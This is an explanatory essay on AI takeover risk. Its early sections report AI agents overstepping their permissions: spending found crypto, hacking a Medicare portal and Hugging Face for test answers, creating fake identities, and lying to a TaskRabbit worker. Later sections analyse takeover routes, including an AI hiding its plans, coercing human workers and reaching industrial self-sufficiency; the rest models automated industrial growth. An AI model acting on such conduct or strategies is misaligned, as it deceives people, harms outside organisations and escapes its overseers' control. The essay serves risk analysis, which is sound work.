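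At least one AI agent has already spent money that nobody gave it. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided and used it to make a payment its task required. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI discovered the payment in September. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also tried to pay for a phone number during a security test, using payment credentials and whatever cryptocurrency it could find. According to Anthropic, the attempt failed and the model then found a free way to continue.

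### Hiring and persuading people

Someone with money can hire people without explaining what the work is for. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes a 2023 test in which the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the TaskRabbit account, so the test is better evidence that the model would readily lie than that an AI can run a workforce.

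More recent agents have needed less help. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that, during the institute's tests of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an agent had created fake online identities to get into secure systems. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that the institute also found that some agents had directed sustained and potentially harmful activity at real people. Such efforts can also fail. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and perform tasks on random web pages, used a form on a Philadelphia police site to suggest that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and that the police learned of it from Anthropic in October.

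The best measurements of AI persuasion come from conversations about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, then measured on a 100-point scale how much they agreed with a statement about that issue. The set-up most heavily optimised for persuasion moved opinion by about 16 points on average, compared with a control group. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

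In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 participants debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 per cent of the cases where the two differed. Without those facts, it did no better than a human. Hackenburg and colleagues found only small gains from tailoring arguments to the individual, so it is unclear how much tailoring matters.

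Both studies used paid participants and measured opinions that people could change without risk. Someone who helped an AI against other people could go to prison, and neither study shows that a chatbot can persuade people to take that risk. However, an AI with access to a large population could look for the few people most willing to help. If one person in 100,000 would knowingly do so, that would be 80,000 people worldwide. Finding them would be difficult, because anyone who refused might go to the police. Paying people for jobs that look ordinary avoids most of this risk and is probably more realistic.

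### Computers and the machines they run

Software has also damaged physical equipment. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. People planned both attacks. The AI incidents of 2026 did much less damage, but nobody had asked the AI to break into the systems it entered.

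In the best-known incident, which came to light in July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because it held the answers. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and that the models were trying to get a good score rather than pursuing a goal they had chosen themselves.

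OpenAI gave an agent a more ordinary task, researching medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible for the portal until 10 September, and the agency's staff took almost 36 hours to notice the message. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

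Anthropic found four such incidents in security tests of its own models, and a wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, although reruns suggested that this was luck. Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

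By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Its agents had also taken over a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there.

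None of these incidents was an attempted takeover. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four cases, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. But they are good evidence that present AI systems can get into real computers without permission and that their makers may not notice for months. They are much weaker evidence about physical power, because the agents mostly reached data rather than equipment and ran on computers their developers could turn off. A system acting against humanity would need to keep running somewhere its developers couldn't reach. Most of the world's machinery also needs somebody on site to load it, clear jams and replace worn parts.

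### Authority that people hand over

An AI doesn't need to hack systems that people have already given it permission to use. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, made this point in a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks an AI's best strategy would in many ways be to do nothing suspicious. If it were as helpful and honest as possible, people would put it in charge of more and more, until it wrote nearly everyone's code and they had learned to trust it. He lists persuasion and cyberattacks among the overrated AI risks, so his concern about takeover doesn't depend on either.

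An AI system given even a little authority can do more with it than the person intended. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and removed a stranger from the list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

Governments are handing over some authority too. Besides the US military contracts with AI developers, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would be the minister responsible for public procurement. The appointment was partly symbolic, since Rama kept formal responsibility for the system. Most current grants of authority are similarly narrow and easy for a person to withdraw. Karnofsky's scenario requires an AI to control so much essential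 work that taking it away would be very disruptive. Ordinary commercial pressure encourages people to hand over more control, but no experiment has tested how far they will go.

### Why killing people early would be suicide

An AI could use all of these channels and still depend on human workers. Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a powerful enough AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. A reply from AI Impacts points out that in a society like today's, the AI would then die too. Data centres draw power from grids that people run, and parts of those grids break constantly. Their specialised chips last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few important companies at each step, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned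 it on the job.

The threshold in the dependence objection is thus self-sufficiency. Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined it in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Intelligence alone would not be enough. If people still did all the repairs at power stations, the AIs might be clever enough to take over the work but have no robots to do it with.

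This is a strong argument against sudden extinction in the near future, but a much weaker one against disempowerment. Rulers have always depended on the people who grow their food, and this has seldom stopped them from ruling. An AI that needed electricians could threaten them or pay them. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while relying on people for important physical work. Workers who could cut off the electricity would have some leverage, but only if enough of them acted together.

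The AI Impacts post considers whether an AI could first learn to do everything itself. It could, but it would have to test those skills, and people could detect a machine practising chip manufacture much more easily than one hiding its intentions. This argument is persuasive if the AI has to build its industry in secret, but less so if companies build that industry themselves, in public and for profit. Cotra expects chipmakers and AI companies to race to automate, so an AI that waited might only have to hide its plans. But waiting is risky, since it gives people more time to discover those plans or to build a rival AI.

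### Robots without nanotechnology

Many sceptics think the takeover argument depends on molecular nanotechnology, because Yudkowsky's best-known scenario uses it. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains why nanotechnology suits such a scenario. Tiny self-copying machines would be quick to build, easy to hide and independent of human labour, and they could also provide better computers. But many people think nanotechnology and superintelligence are both unlikely, so a scenario that needs both seems even less likely.

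The essay therefore assumes that neither is possible. Instead, it describes an AI that gains control of one country through human figureheads, builds a large robotic industry there and only then attacks everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones. Each step uses familiar kinds of technology. However, ordinary factories are visible, and other countries could bomb them before they were finished. The essay calls chip factories the main difficulty and suggests about a year for the construction, which seems very optimistic given how long people take to build just one. It is more convincing in its main conclusion that an AI that wanted to continue without people would need machines, microscopic or not, to do their physical work.

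### How much of modern industry would have to survive

People who accept all this still disagree about how much industry an AI would need to replace. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening in the first 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never happening.

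Lee bases his view partly on delivery robots he saw at George Mason University six years earlier. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He also thinks robot bodies are far from good enough, because human hands have many touch sensors and human bodies last for decades with little maintenance. Cotra thinks poor control software is the larger problem. If she is right, better AI would make existing robot bodies much more useful.

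Their other main disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee asks how long the rest of humanity would take to restart the chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take decades. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge beforehand because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general learner could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's example is a good reason not to assume that a superintelligence could operate any machine after reading the manual. But it concerns human learners, and he and Cotra disagree about how much faster a superintelligence would learn.

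An AI might also manage for a while with far less than today's supply chains. Suppose everyone died and left one capable AI running on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels, and each working set would run another copy of the AI. The world's solar panels have a peak output of more than 2,000 gigawatts. At an average of 15 per cent of that, they would supply about 300 gigawatts, while AI data centres use tens of gigawatts. If half of the remaining chips failed every six years, about a tenth would still work after 20 years, so the AI would have that long to learn to make simpler chips.

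The difficulty is getting through the first weeks. The grid would probably fail within days, and most solar panels shut down with it unless somebody rewires them. The robots would have to do that work, and repair each other, before they broke down. The plan also assumes an AI that can run on very little hardware. *But won't we run out of data*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that this is possible in principle, since a human runs on about 100 watts, but today's best models need much more. An AI with long-term goals would take a huge gamble by relying on this plan when it could wait.

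While the AI waited, it might come to need fewer people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions now sustain the world's AI systems, and she would like somebody to map the production chain and count them. She thinks millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of human helpers. Lee disagrees, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If robots did 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would still have to be there for the last 1 per cent. He accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts they would put up with it. Their consent would matter much less if the AI needed only thousands of people, because it might be able to recruit that many through bribery or threats.

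## How fast automated industry could copy itself with existing methods

An AI that waited for people to automate industry would still need that industry to become very large. Industry today grows by only a few per cent a year, mainly because labour is limited. A company that buys a second excavator needs a second driver, and drivers can't be manufactured. Firms keep adding equipment and buildings, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) attributes the largest share of long-run American growth to them. But eventually there is nobody to run an extra machine, so it isn't worth building. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

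Damon Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. In that article and a more technical series, he asks how fast an economy could grow if its factories could make their own workers. He supposes that somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He doesn't assume superintelligence or any new technology apart from the AI itself, so his estimate is based on existing machines, with robots and computers replacing human workers.

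Economies have become less dependent on a fixed input before. For most of history the scarce input was land, which supplied food and fuel. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* draws on a 2025 model of the British economy by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, and attributes much of the growth of the Industrial Revolution to Britain's falling dependence on land. If robots can replace human workers, dependence on labour would fall in the same way.

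### What robots cost and what they can do

Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. These prices are at the low end, but in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of his series, Binder estimates that current humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering. He expects mass production to bring the price down to tens of thousands, since humanoids, like cars, consist mainly of metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors.

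Solar panels became about 20 per cent cheaper each time the total number ever made doubled. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that robots might do the same. If so, a $200,000 robot would cost about $21,000 after ten doublings, which is roughly a thousandfold increase in total production.

Robots fall further short on skill than on price. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared their general dexterity to that of an extremely drunk person. Binder, like Cotra, blames the control software. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them, so machines can do skilled work when they are controlled well. Some factories already need very few people. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a plant near Mount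 Fuji where the Japanese manufacturer FANUC has had robots assembling other robots around the clock since 2001. But assembly is only the last step of production, and robots that put together purchased parts are still far from an industry that can copy itself.

Binder's example shows why investors would want robots that worked well. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. It has to work 1,000 hours to pay for itself:

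$30,000 ÷ $30 per hour = 1,000 hours

A week has 168 hours, so a robot that never stops pays for itself in about six weeks. One that worked a 40-hour week would take 25. The example leaves out the computing that controls the robot. For this, Binder uses a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling. Binder also uses Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power, which implies that one server could do the thinking of about 30 people at once. That adds about $14,000 per robot and lengthens the payback to nearly nine weeks. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If each robot needed ten times as much computing, the payback would take about eight months.

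Lee's worry that robot bodies wear out much sooner than human ones matters less at these prices, because a robot that broke down irreparably after a year would already have paid for itself several times. The six-week payback time applies only to the first robots, because the price of the work they do would fall as robots multiplied. It also differs from the time an industry would take to double, because the industry has to build the mines, mills and power stations where the robots would work, as well as the robots themselves.

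### A toy economy

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s to keep track of such dependencies. Statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from which industries, and put the answers in a table. The entry for aluminium smelting might record the electricity, ore and machining that go into it. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest an economy with fixed methods could grow if it put all its output back into production.

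An economy that makes only steel and machines is enough to show how this works. A tenth of its machines wear out each year, and we assume for now that labour is free.

| Output in a year | Machines needed | Steel used up |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tonnes of steel | 1 | none |
| 1 new machine | 1 | 10 tonnes |

Say it starts with 100 machines. It grows fastest when the machine shops use exactly as much steel as the steelworks produce. If *m* machines make steel, they produce 40*m* tonnes, and the other 100 − *m* machines need 10 × (100 − *m*) tonnes. The two are equal when *m* is 20. So 20 machines make 800 tonnes of steel, and 80 machines turn it into 80 new machines. Ten of these replace worn-out ones and 70 are a net addition, a growth rate of 0.7 a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, growth compounds continuously:

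doubling time = 0.693 ÷ growth rate = 0.693 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1 year

If every machine needed a human operator and the country had only 100 operators, the economy would stop growing, because only the ten replacement machines would be of any use. If robots were the operators instead, and each took a tenth as much steel and machine time to make as a machine does, the same 100 machines could make about 73 machines with robots to run them. The doubling time would rise only to 1.1 years. If each robot took as much steel and machine time as a machine, the doubling time would be 2.3 years.

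How fast the economy doubles also depends on its mix of industries. With 50 machines in each industry, it would make 2,000 tonnes of steel, use only 500 and take 1.7 years to double. An economy with the wrong mix has to correct it before it can grow at its maximum rate.

For a real economy the calculation has the same form, with one line for every product:

output = amount used up in making other things + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × amount built into equipment

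In the toy economy, the line for machines is 80 = 0 + 10 + 0.7 × 100. Von Neumann's maximum is the highest growth rate that satisfies all the lines at once, and a computer can find it for hundreds of industries.

### Binder's estimate

Binder did this with the US government's 2017 tables, the latest detailed set, which cover 402 industries (398 in the technical version). He finds that a fully automated economy using American methods could double its physical output roughly every year. Other rich countries' tables give similar results. The table below shows doubling times in years, calculated from the growth rates in his series. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

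| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| A moderate level of consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

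Binder thinks a robot economy would fall somewhere between the last two columns. The bottom row uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save. In a simpler case from his article, the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months. The goods and services for people would double just as fast, so rapid growth wouldn't require anyone to live in poverty.

In the economy that grows this fast, machinery makes up about 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent today, and construction nearly 20 per cent, compared with 5. Whether AI can replace babysitters or lawyers hardly matters to this growth, because neither job produces physical inputs such as steel.

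Binder goes too far when he writes in his article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. In his own series, with plants running as they do now, that increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. This is a large effect, though a doubling time of 2.1 years would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

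The calculation rests on conservative assumptions about technology but optimistic ones about organisation. Von Neumann's maximum assumes that every industry expands in exactly the right proportion. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, although its factories depend on Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines. Chip plants make up a small part of the table's dollar total, which may hide how hard it would be to build many more of them.

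### Faster growth with old methods

Today's factories save on labour because labour is expensive. If robots made labour cheap, those factories would be poorly designed for the new prices. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* examines how fast an economy could grow if producers chose again from methods that people already use or used in the past.

Automated industry could save by leaving out things machines don't need, such as offices, payroll departments and cabs for drivers. It could also use cheaper equipment. A machine built to last 30 years makes sense when the economy grows slowly, but if the economy doubles every year, that machine will be a tiny part of it for nearly all of those 30 years. It would be better to build a flimsier machine and replace it. Older methods could help too. A 1947 steel mill used many more workers but less machinery for each tonne of steel, which would be a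 good trade if the workers were cheap robots.

Binder's central estimate with these changes combined is a doubling time of four to eight months. This is more speculative than his one-year figure, because he has to extrapolate from how firms respond to small wage changes to how they would respond to a collapse in the cost of labour. He warns against taking some of the resulting numbers too seriously.

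Waiting also becomes more expensive as growth speeds up. He shows this with an economy that has only one industry. If it would grow at rate *a* with no delays, and new equipment takes *d* years to come into use, the actual rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*g* × *d*)

A half-year delay would lengthen an economy's doubling time from ten months to fourteen. If better methods then made its equipment twice as productive, the economy would need more than eight months to double, compared with about five without the delay.

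### Getting there from today's economy

No country has an economy like this now. The United States has too many shops and houses for the fastest growth, and far too few machine-tool makers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the shift to such an economy with 71 broader sectors, holding people's consumption at its present level. He imagines a planner who directs investment towards the fastest-growing mix as quickly as existing factories allow.

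Machinery and metals double within months because today's output is small compared with what rapid growth would need. Utilities, which supply electricity, are the slowest of the important sectors because they are already large and power stations take a lot of equipment to build. Binder uses their output as the best single measure of the economy's size. Utility output takes about 4.3 years to double if plants run as they do now, and 2.4 years if they run day and night. If half of output is saved and construction delays last half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with plants running day and night, and the second takes another 2.3 years.

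Robots would not be the main constraint. Their number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth, if plants run day and night. For comparison, Binder cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply.

The early years would look like an investment boom. Firms would compete for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper, and factories might hire more people for a while. Tearing down existing buildings for parts would hardly help, because most are in use and a house contains little that a factory needs. In a simplified version of the model, investing 13 per cent of national income in an automated sector doubles total output in about five years. Investing only 0.1 per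 cent still doubles it in about twelve, because the automated sector supplies most of its own growth.

### A second estimate

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide the process into stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, who supply the hands while the AI supplies the expertise. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and autonomous factories using present physical technology copy themselves about once a year. (Their third stage, nanotechnology, would be much faster and is much more disputed.)

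Their figure for autonomous factories agrees with Binder's, which is mildly reassuring, though the two estimates are not fully independent. Davidson commented on Binder's drafts, and both estimates assume full automation. The tenfold increase in the first stage is harder to believe. In Binder's faster case, utilities take nearly five years to grow eightfold, even with robots doing the work and no construction delays. To grow faster than that with human workers, the AI systems would have to make workers and equipment far more productive, a possibility that Binder leaves out. Still, the first stage shows that industry could start to grow unusually fast before anyone has built a good robot.

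MacAskill and Moorhouse give a rougher example, with slower growth. They note that factories and power plants take one to three years to build, not counting the time for permits. If automated factories could each build a copy in two years, and three-quarters of them did so while the rest made other things, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years.

### What would lower the growth rate

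Scarce materials slow growth less than people usually expect. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost has little overall effect. Binder estimates that over the first few doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne as now, and mining iron about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year.

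Energy is a bigger problem. Building the equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore estimates growth for an economy that replaces fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. Ignoring construction delays, it would double in about a year and a half, and his article describes the doubling time as closer to two years than one. The solar version may be optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which is not enough to last a night.

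Slow construction also lowers the growth rate. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If every building came into use two years after the economy paid for it, the doubling time would rise from about 10 months to 17. Permits could cause delays that long, so a country that allowed robots but regulated building strictly would grow more slowly, though still fast.

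The effect of consumption is the easiest to change, because people decide how much to consume. A government in a military race might save nearly all output. An AI that had taken control of an economy would have no reason to produce consumer goods beyond those needed to keep any human workers alive and cooperative.

### What would delay the start or cap the growth

Some jobs may resist automation for a long time. Binder points out that people whose jobs disappear could do the jobs that remain. If robots took over 19 of every 20 tasks, production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers. The remaining tasks would then cap growth until somebody automated them too.

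Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate this more generally. Let *f* be the share of tasks that nobody can automate, and let ρ measure how well more of one task makes up for too little of another. When tasks depend on one another, ρ is negative. If machines could do unlimited amounts of the automated tasks, output would rise by a factor of

*f*^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

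If people still do a tenth of tasks and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold. It rises tenfold even if more of one task can never make up for a shortage of another. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that these figures are too high because they assume unlimited machine labour.

Both calculations also assume that workers can move to wherever they are needed. An accountant can't become a chip-plant engineer in a month, and Lee's last 1 per cent of jobs at a Chilean mine would still have to be done in Chile. So a few tasks that are hard to automate, in places without enough suitable workers, could slow growth much earlier than the calculations imply.

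Slow adoption mainly affects the start of explosive growth. Binder argues that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption matter little compared with that uncertainty. He also expects firms to take on AI workers more the way they hire skilled immigrants than the way they adopted cars or trains. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks slow adoption rules out explosive growth, but a few years would matter a great deal to people trying to notice a dangerous AI and stop it.

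Regulation could delay the start for much longer, or prevent it if every important country took part. Binder doubts that they would, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and the first country to allow one would soon be far richer. He argues similarly in Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that competition makes restraint unstable. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of Britain, which tried to keep its new industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machinery. But between the 1780s and the 1840s smugglers often got both out of the country, and Britain eventually repealed the bans as futile. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, though they accept that large data centres make enforcement easier for now. Nuclear power is a precedent against their view, since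 several rich countries have held back a valuable technology for decades. They answer that AI is more like nuclear weapons, because of the military advantage it could bring.

### The economists' case

Most economists who study growth expect something much slower. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, of Stanford, make the best-developed case for this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They argue that production is a chain of tasks, limited by its weakest links. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so if the other tasks stayed as they are, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

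Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises their finding that automation accounts for around half of past economic growth. They also calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they had, productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower. Most of the gain comes from giving machines more tasks rather than from improving them at the same tasks. In a separate paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that the large gains will come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that weak links may still make the dangers arrive sooner, since damage to one link can do great harm.

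Their forecasts are therefore modest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from the paper in which AI raises output by 4 per cent by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. In a reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, largely on the view that automation will come sooner.

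The main disagreement is about when machines will be able to do nearly everything. Binder starts from the point where they can. Jones and Tonetti's result suggests that growth would be fast from there, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have, and weak links stop holding machines back once no important task depends on people. Their work is a strong reason to doubt that an industrial explosion is close, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence with capable robots could do. Grilo (2026), in a post also titled *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

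The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output, while economists mostly use gross domestic product (GDP), which gives a product less weight as people spend a smaller share of their money on it. If robots made machines almost free but haircuts stayed expensive, the number of machines could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly. The economist Phil Trammell even says, in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, that real GDP "is not a quantity". The number of machines is the more useful measure for a conflict.

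The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) grants that AI will speed up growth considerably but doubts that the economy could sustain 30 per cent a year. One reason it gives is that if owners spent all their income on building more capital, output would outrun demand and profits would collapse. This is a real difficulty for companies that have to sell what they make, but it would not limit a superintelligence acting against humanity, which would want the machines for its own use.

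## Self-replicating industry from ordinary materials

Algae and trees are solar-powered systems that copy themselves without anybody's help, using carbon from the air, water and a few dissolved minerals. They show that this kind of machine is physically possible. Some organisms also double far faster than once a year, the rate Binder calculated for automated industry using existing methods.

| Organism | What it lives on | Doubling time |
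|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, the fastest known bacterium | Ready-made nutrients | About 10 minutes |
| *E. coli* in a rich broth | Ready-made nutrients | 20 minutes |
| Fastest single-celled algae and cyanobacteria | Sunlight | A couple of hours |
| Duckweed, a tiny floating plant | Sunlight | 1.3 to 4.5 days |
| Ammonia-oxidising archaea | Ammonia | A day to several months |
| Bacteria in the deep-sea crust | Chemicals in rock | Years |

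Trees are slow by comparison. An oak usually takes 20 years or more to bear its first acorns, though it also builds a trunk that can stand for centuries.

Physics limits how short these times can be. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) estimates the limit by imagining a cell in which every molecule copies itself. The proteins of a ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, contain about 7,400 links, and the fastest known cells add about 20 links a second. Copying them all would take about six minutes, not far below the ten minutes that *Vibrio natriegens* needs. The bacteria in the deep-sea crust are slow because so little energy reaches them that gathering enough for a copy takes years.

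Bacteria use roughly 10 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram of dry mass they add. Making a kilogram of steel takes about 13 MJ and a kilogram of aluminium about 76, so producing materials for machines doesn't take vastly more energy than growing living matter. Bacteria have an advantage in this comparison because they start with food, while a steelworks has to extract iron from ore. Algae have a similar advantage because they absorb what they need from water and air, while a copper mine has to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

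Algae therefore show that no law of physics prevents a solar-powered system from doubling in hours, but not that a system made of steel and silicon could do it. Algae can't generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or send power over a distance, as Binder points out, so nothing much like them could run an economy.

### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) discusses an old argument that a machine can't copy itself. The machine would need a complete description of itself. But the description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

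John von Neumann, whose growth calculation Binder used, found a way round this in the 1940s. He imagined a machine floating among spare parts, with a tape of instructions. The machine picks up parts one at a time, keeps those the tape calls for and joins them together until it has built a second machine. Then it copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine, so the tape never has to describe itself. Cells use DNA in much the same way, both as instructions and as something to copy. Von Neumann later proved that a machine could copy itself like this in a simpler world, a grid of squares that each take one of 29 states.

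His proof showed that a machine can copy itself in principle, but it left out most of the engineering, because the floating machine is surrounded by ready-made parts. How impressive a self-copying machine is depends on what its surroundings supply. In an extreme example from Freitas and Gilbreath, a robot can "reproduce" very easily because it only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot.

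Later designers tried to start from raw materials. The mathematician Edward Moore proposed artificial plants for the seashore, which would take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium and chlorine from the sea, and silicon from the beach. Freitas and Merkle reprint his description in their 2004 history of the subject. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a whole factory for the Moon.

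The factory would start as a 100-tonne "seed". Paving robots would melt lunar soil into slabs for a floor, and mining robots would dig up more soil for chemical processing. Other machines would cast and cut the resulting metals into parts, and assembly robots would use the parts to extend the factory. The seed would cover a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells, and need 1.7 megawatts of power (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). The designers assumed the often-quoted figure of one year for the seed to make its own weight in components, rather than deriving it from the machinery.

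Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated that such a factory could produce about a million tonnes a year after ten years and more than 4 billion after 18, which was roughly the world's industrial output at the time. These figures assume that all the machines work together on the next unit and that each new unit joins in immediately. If each factory instead spent a full year building one complete copy, the same starting point would give about 51,000 tonnes a year after ten years and 13 million after 18. The 18-year figure is 300 times smaller only because new equipment starts work later.

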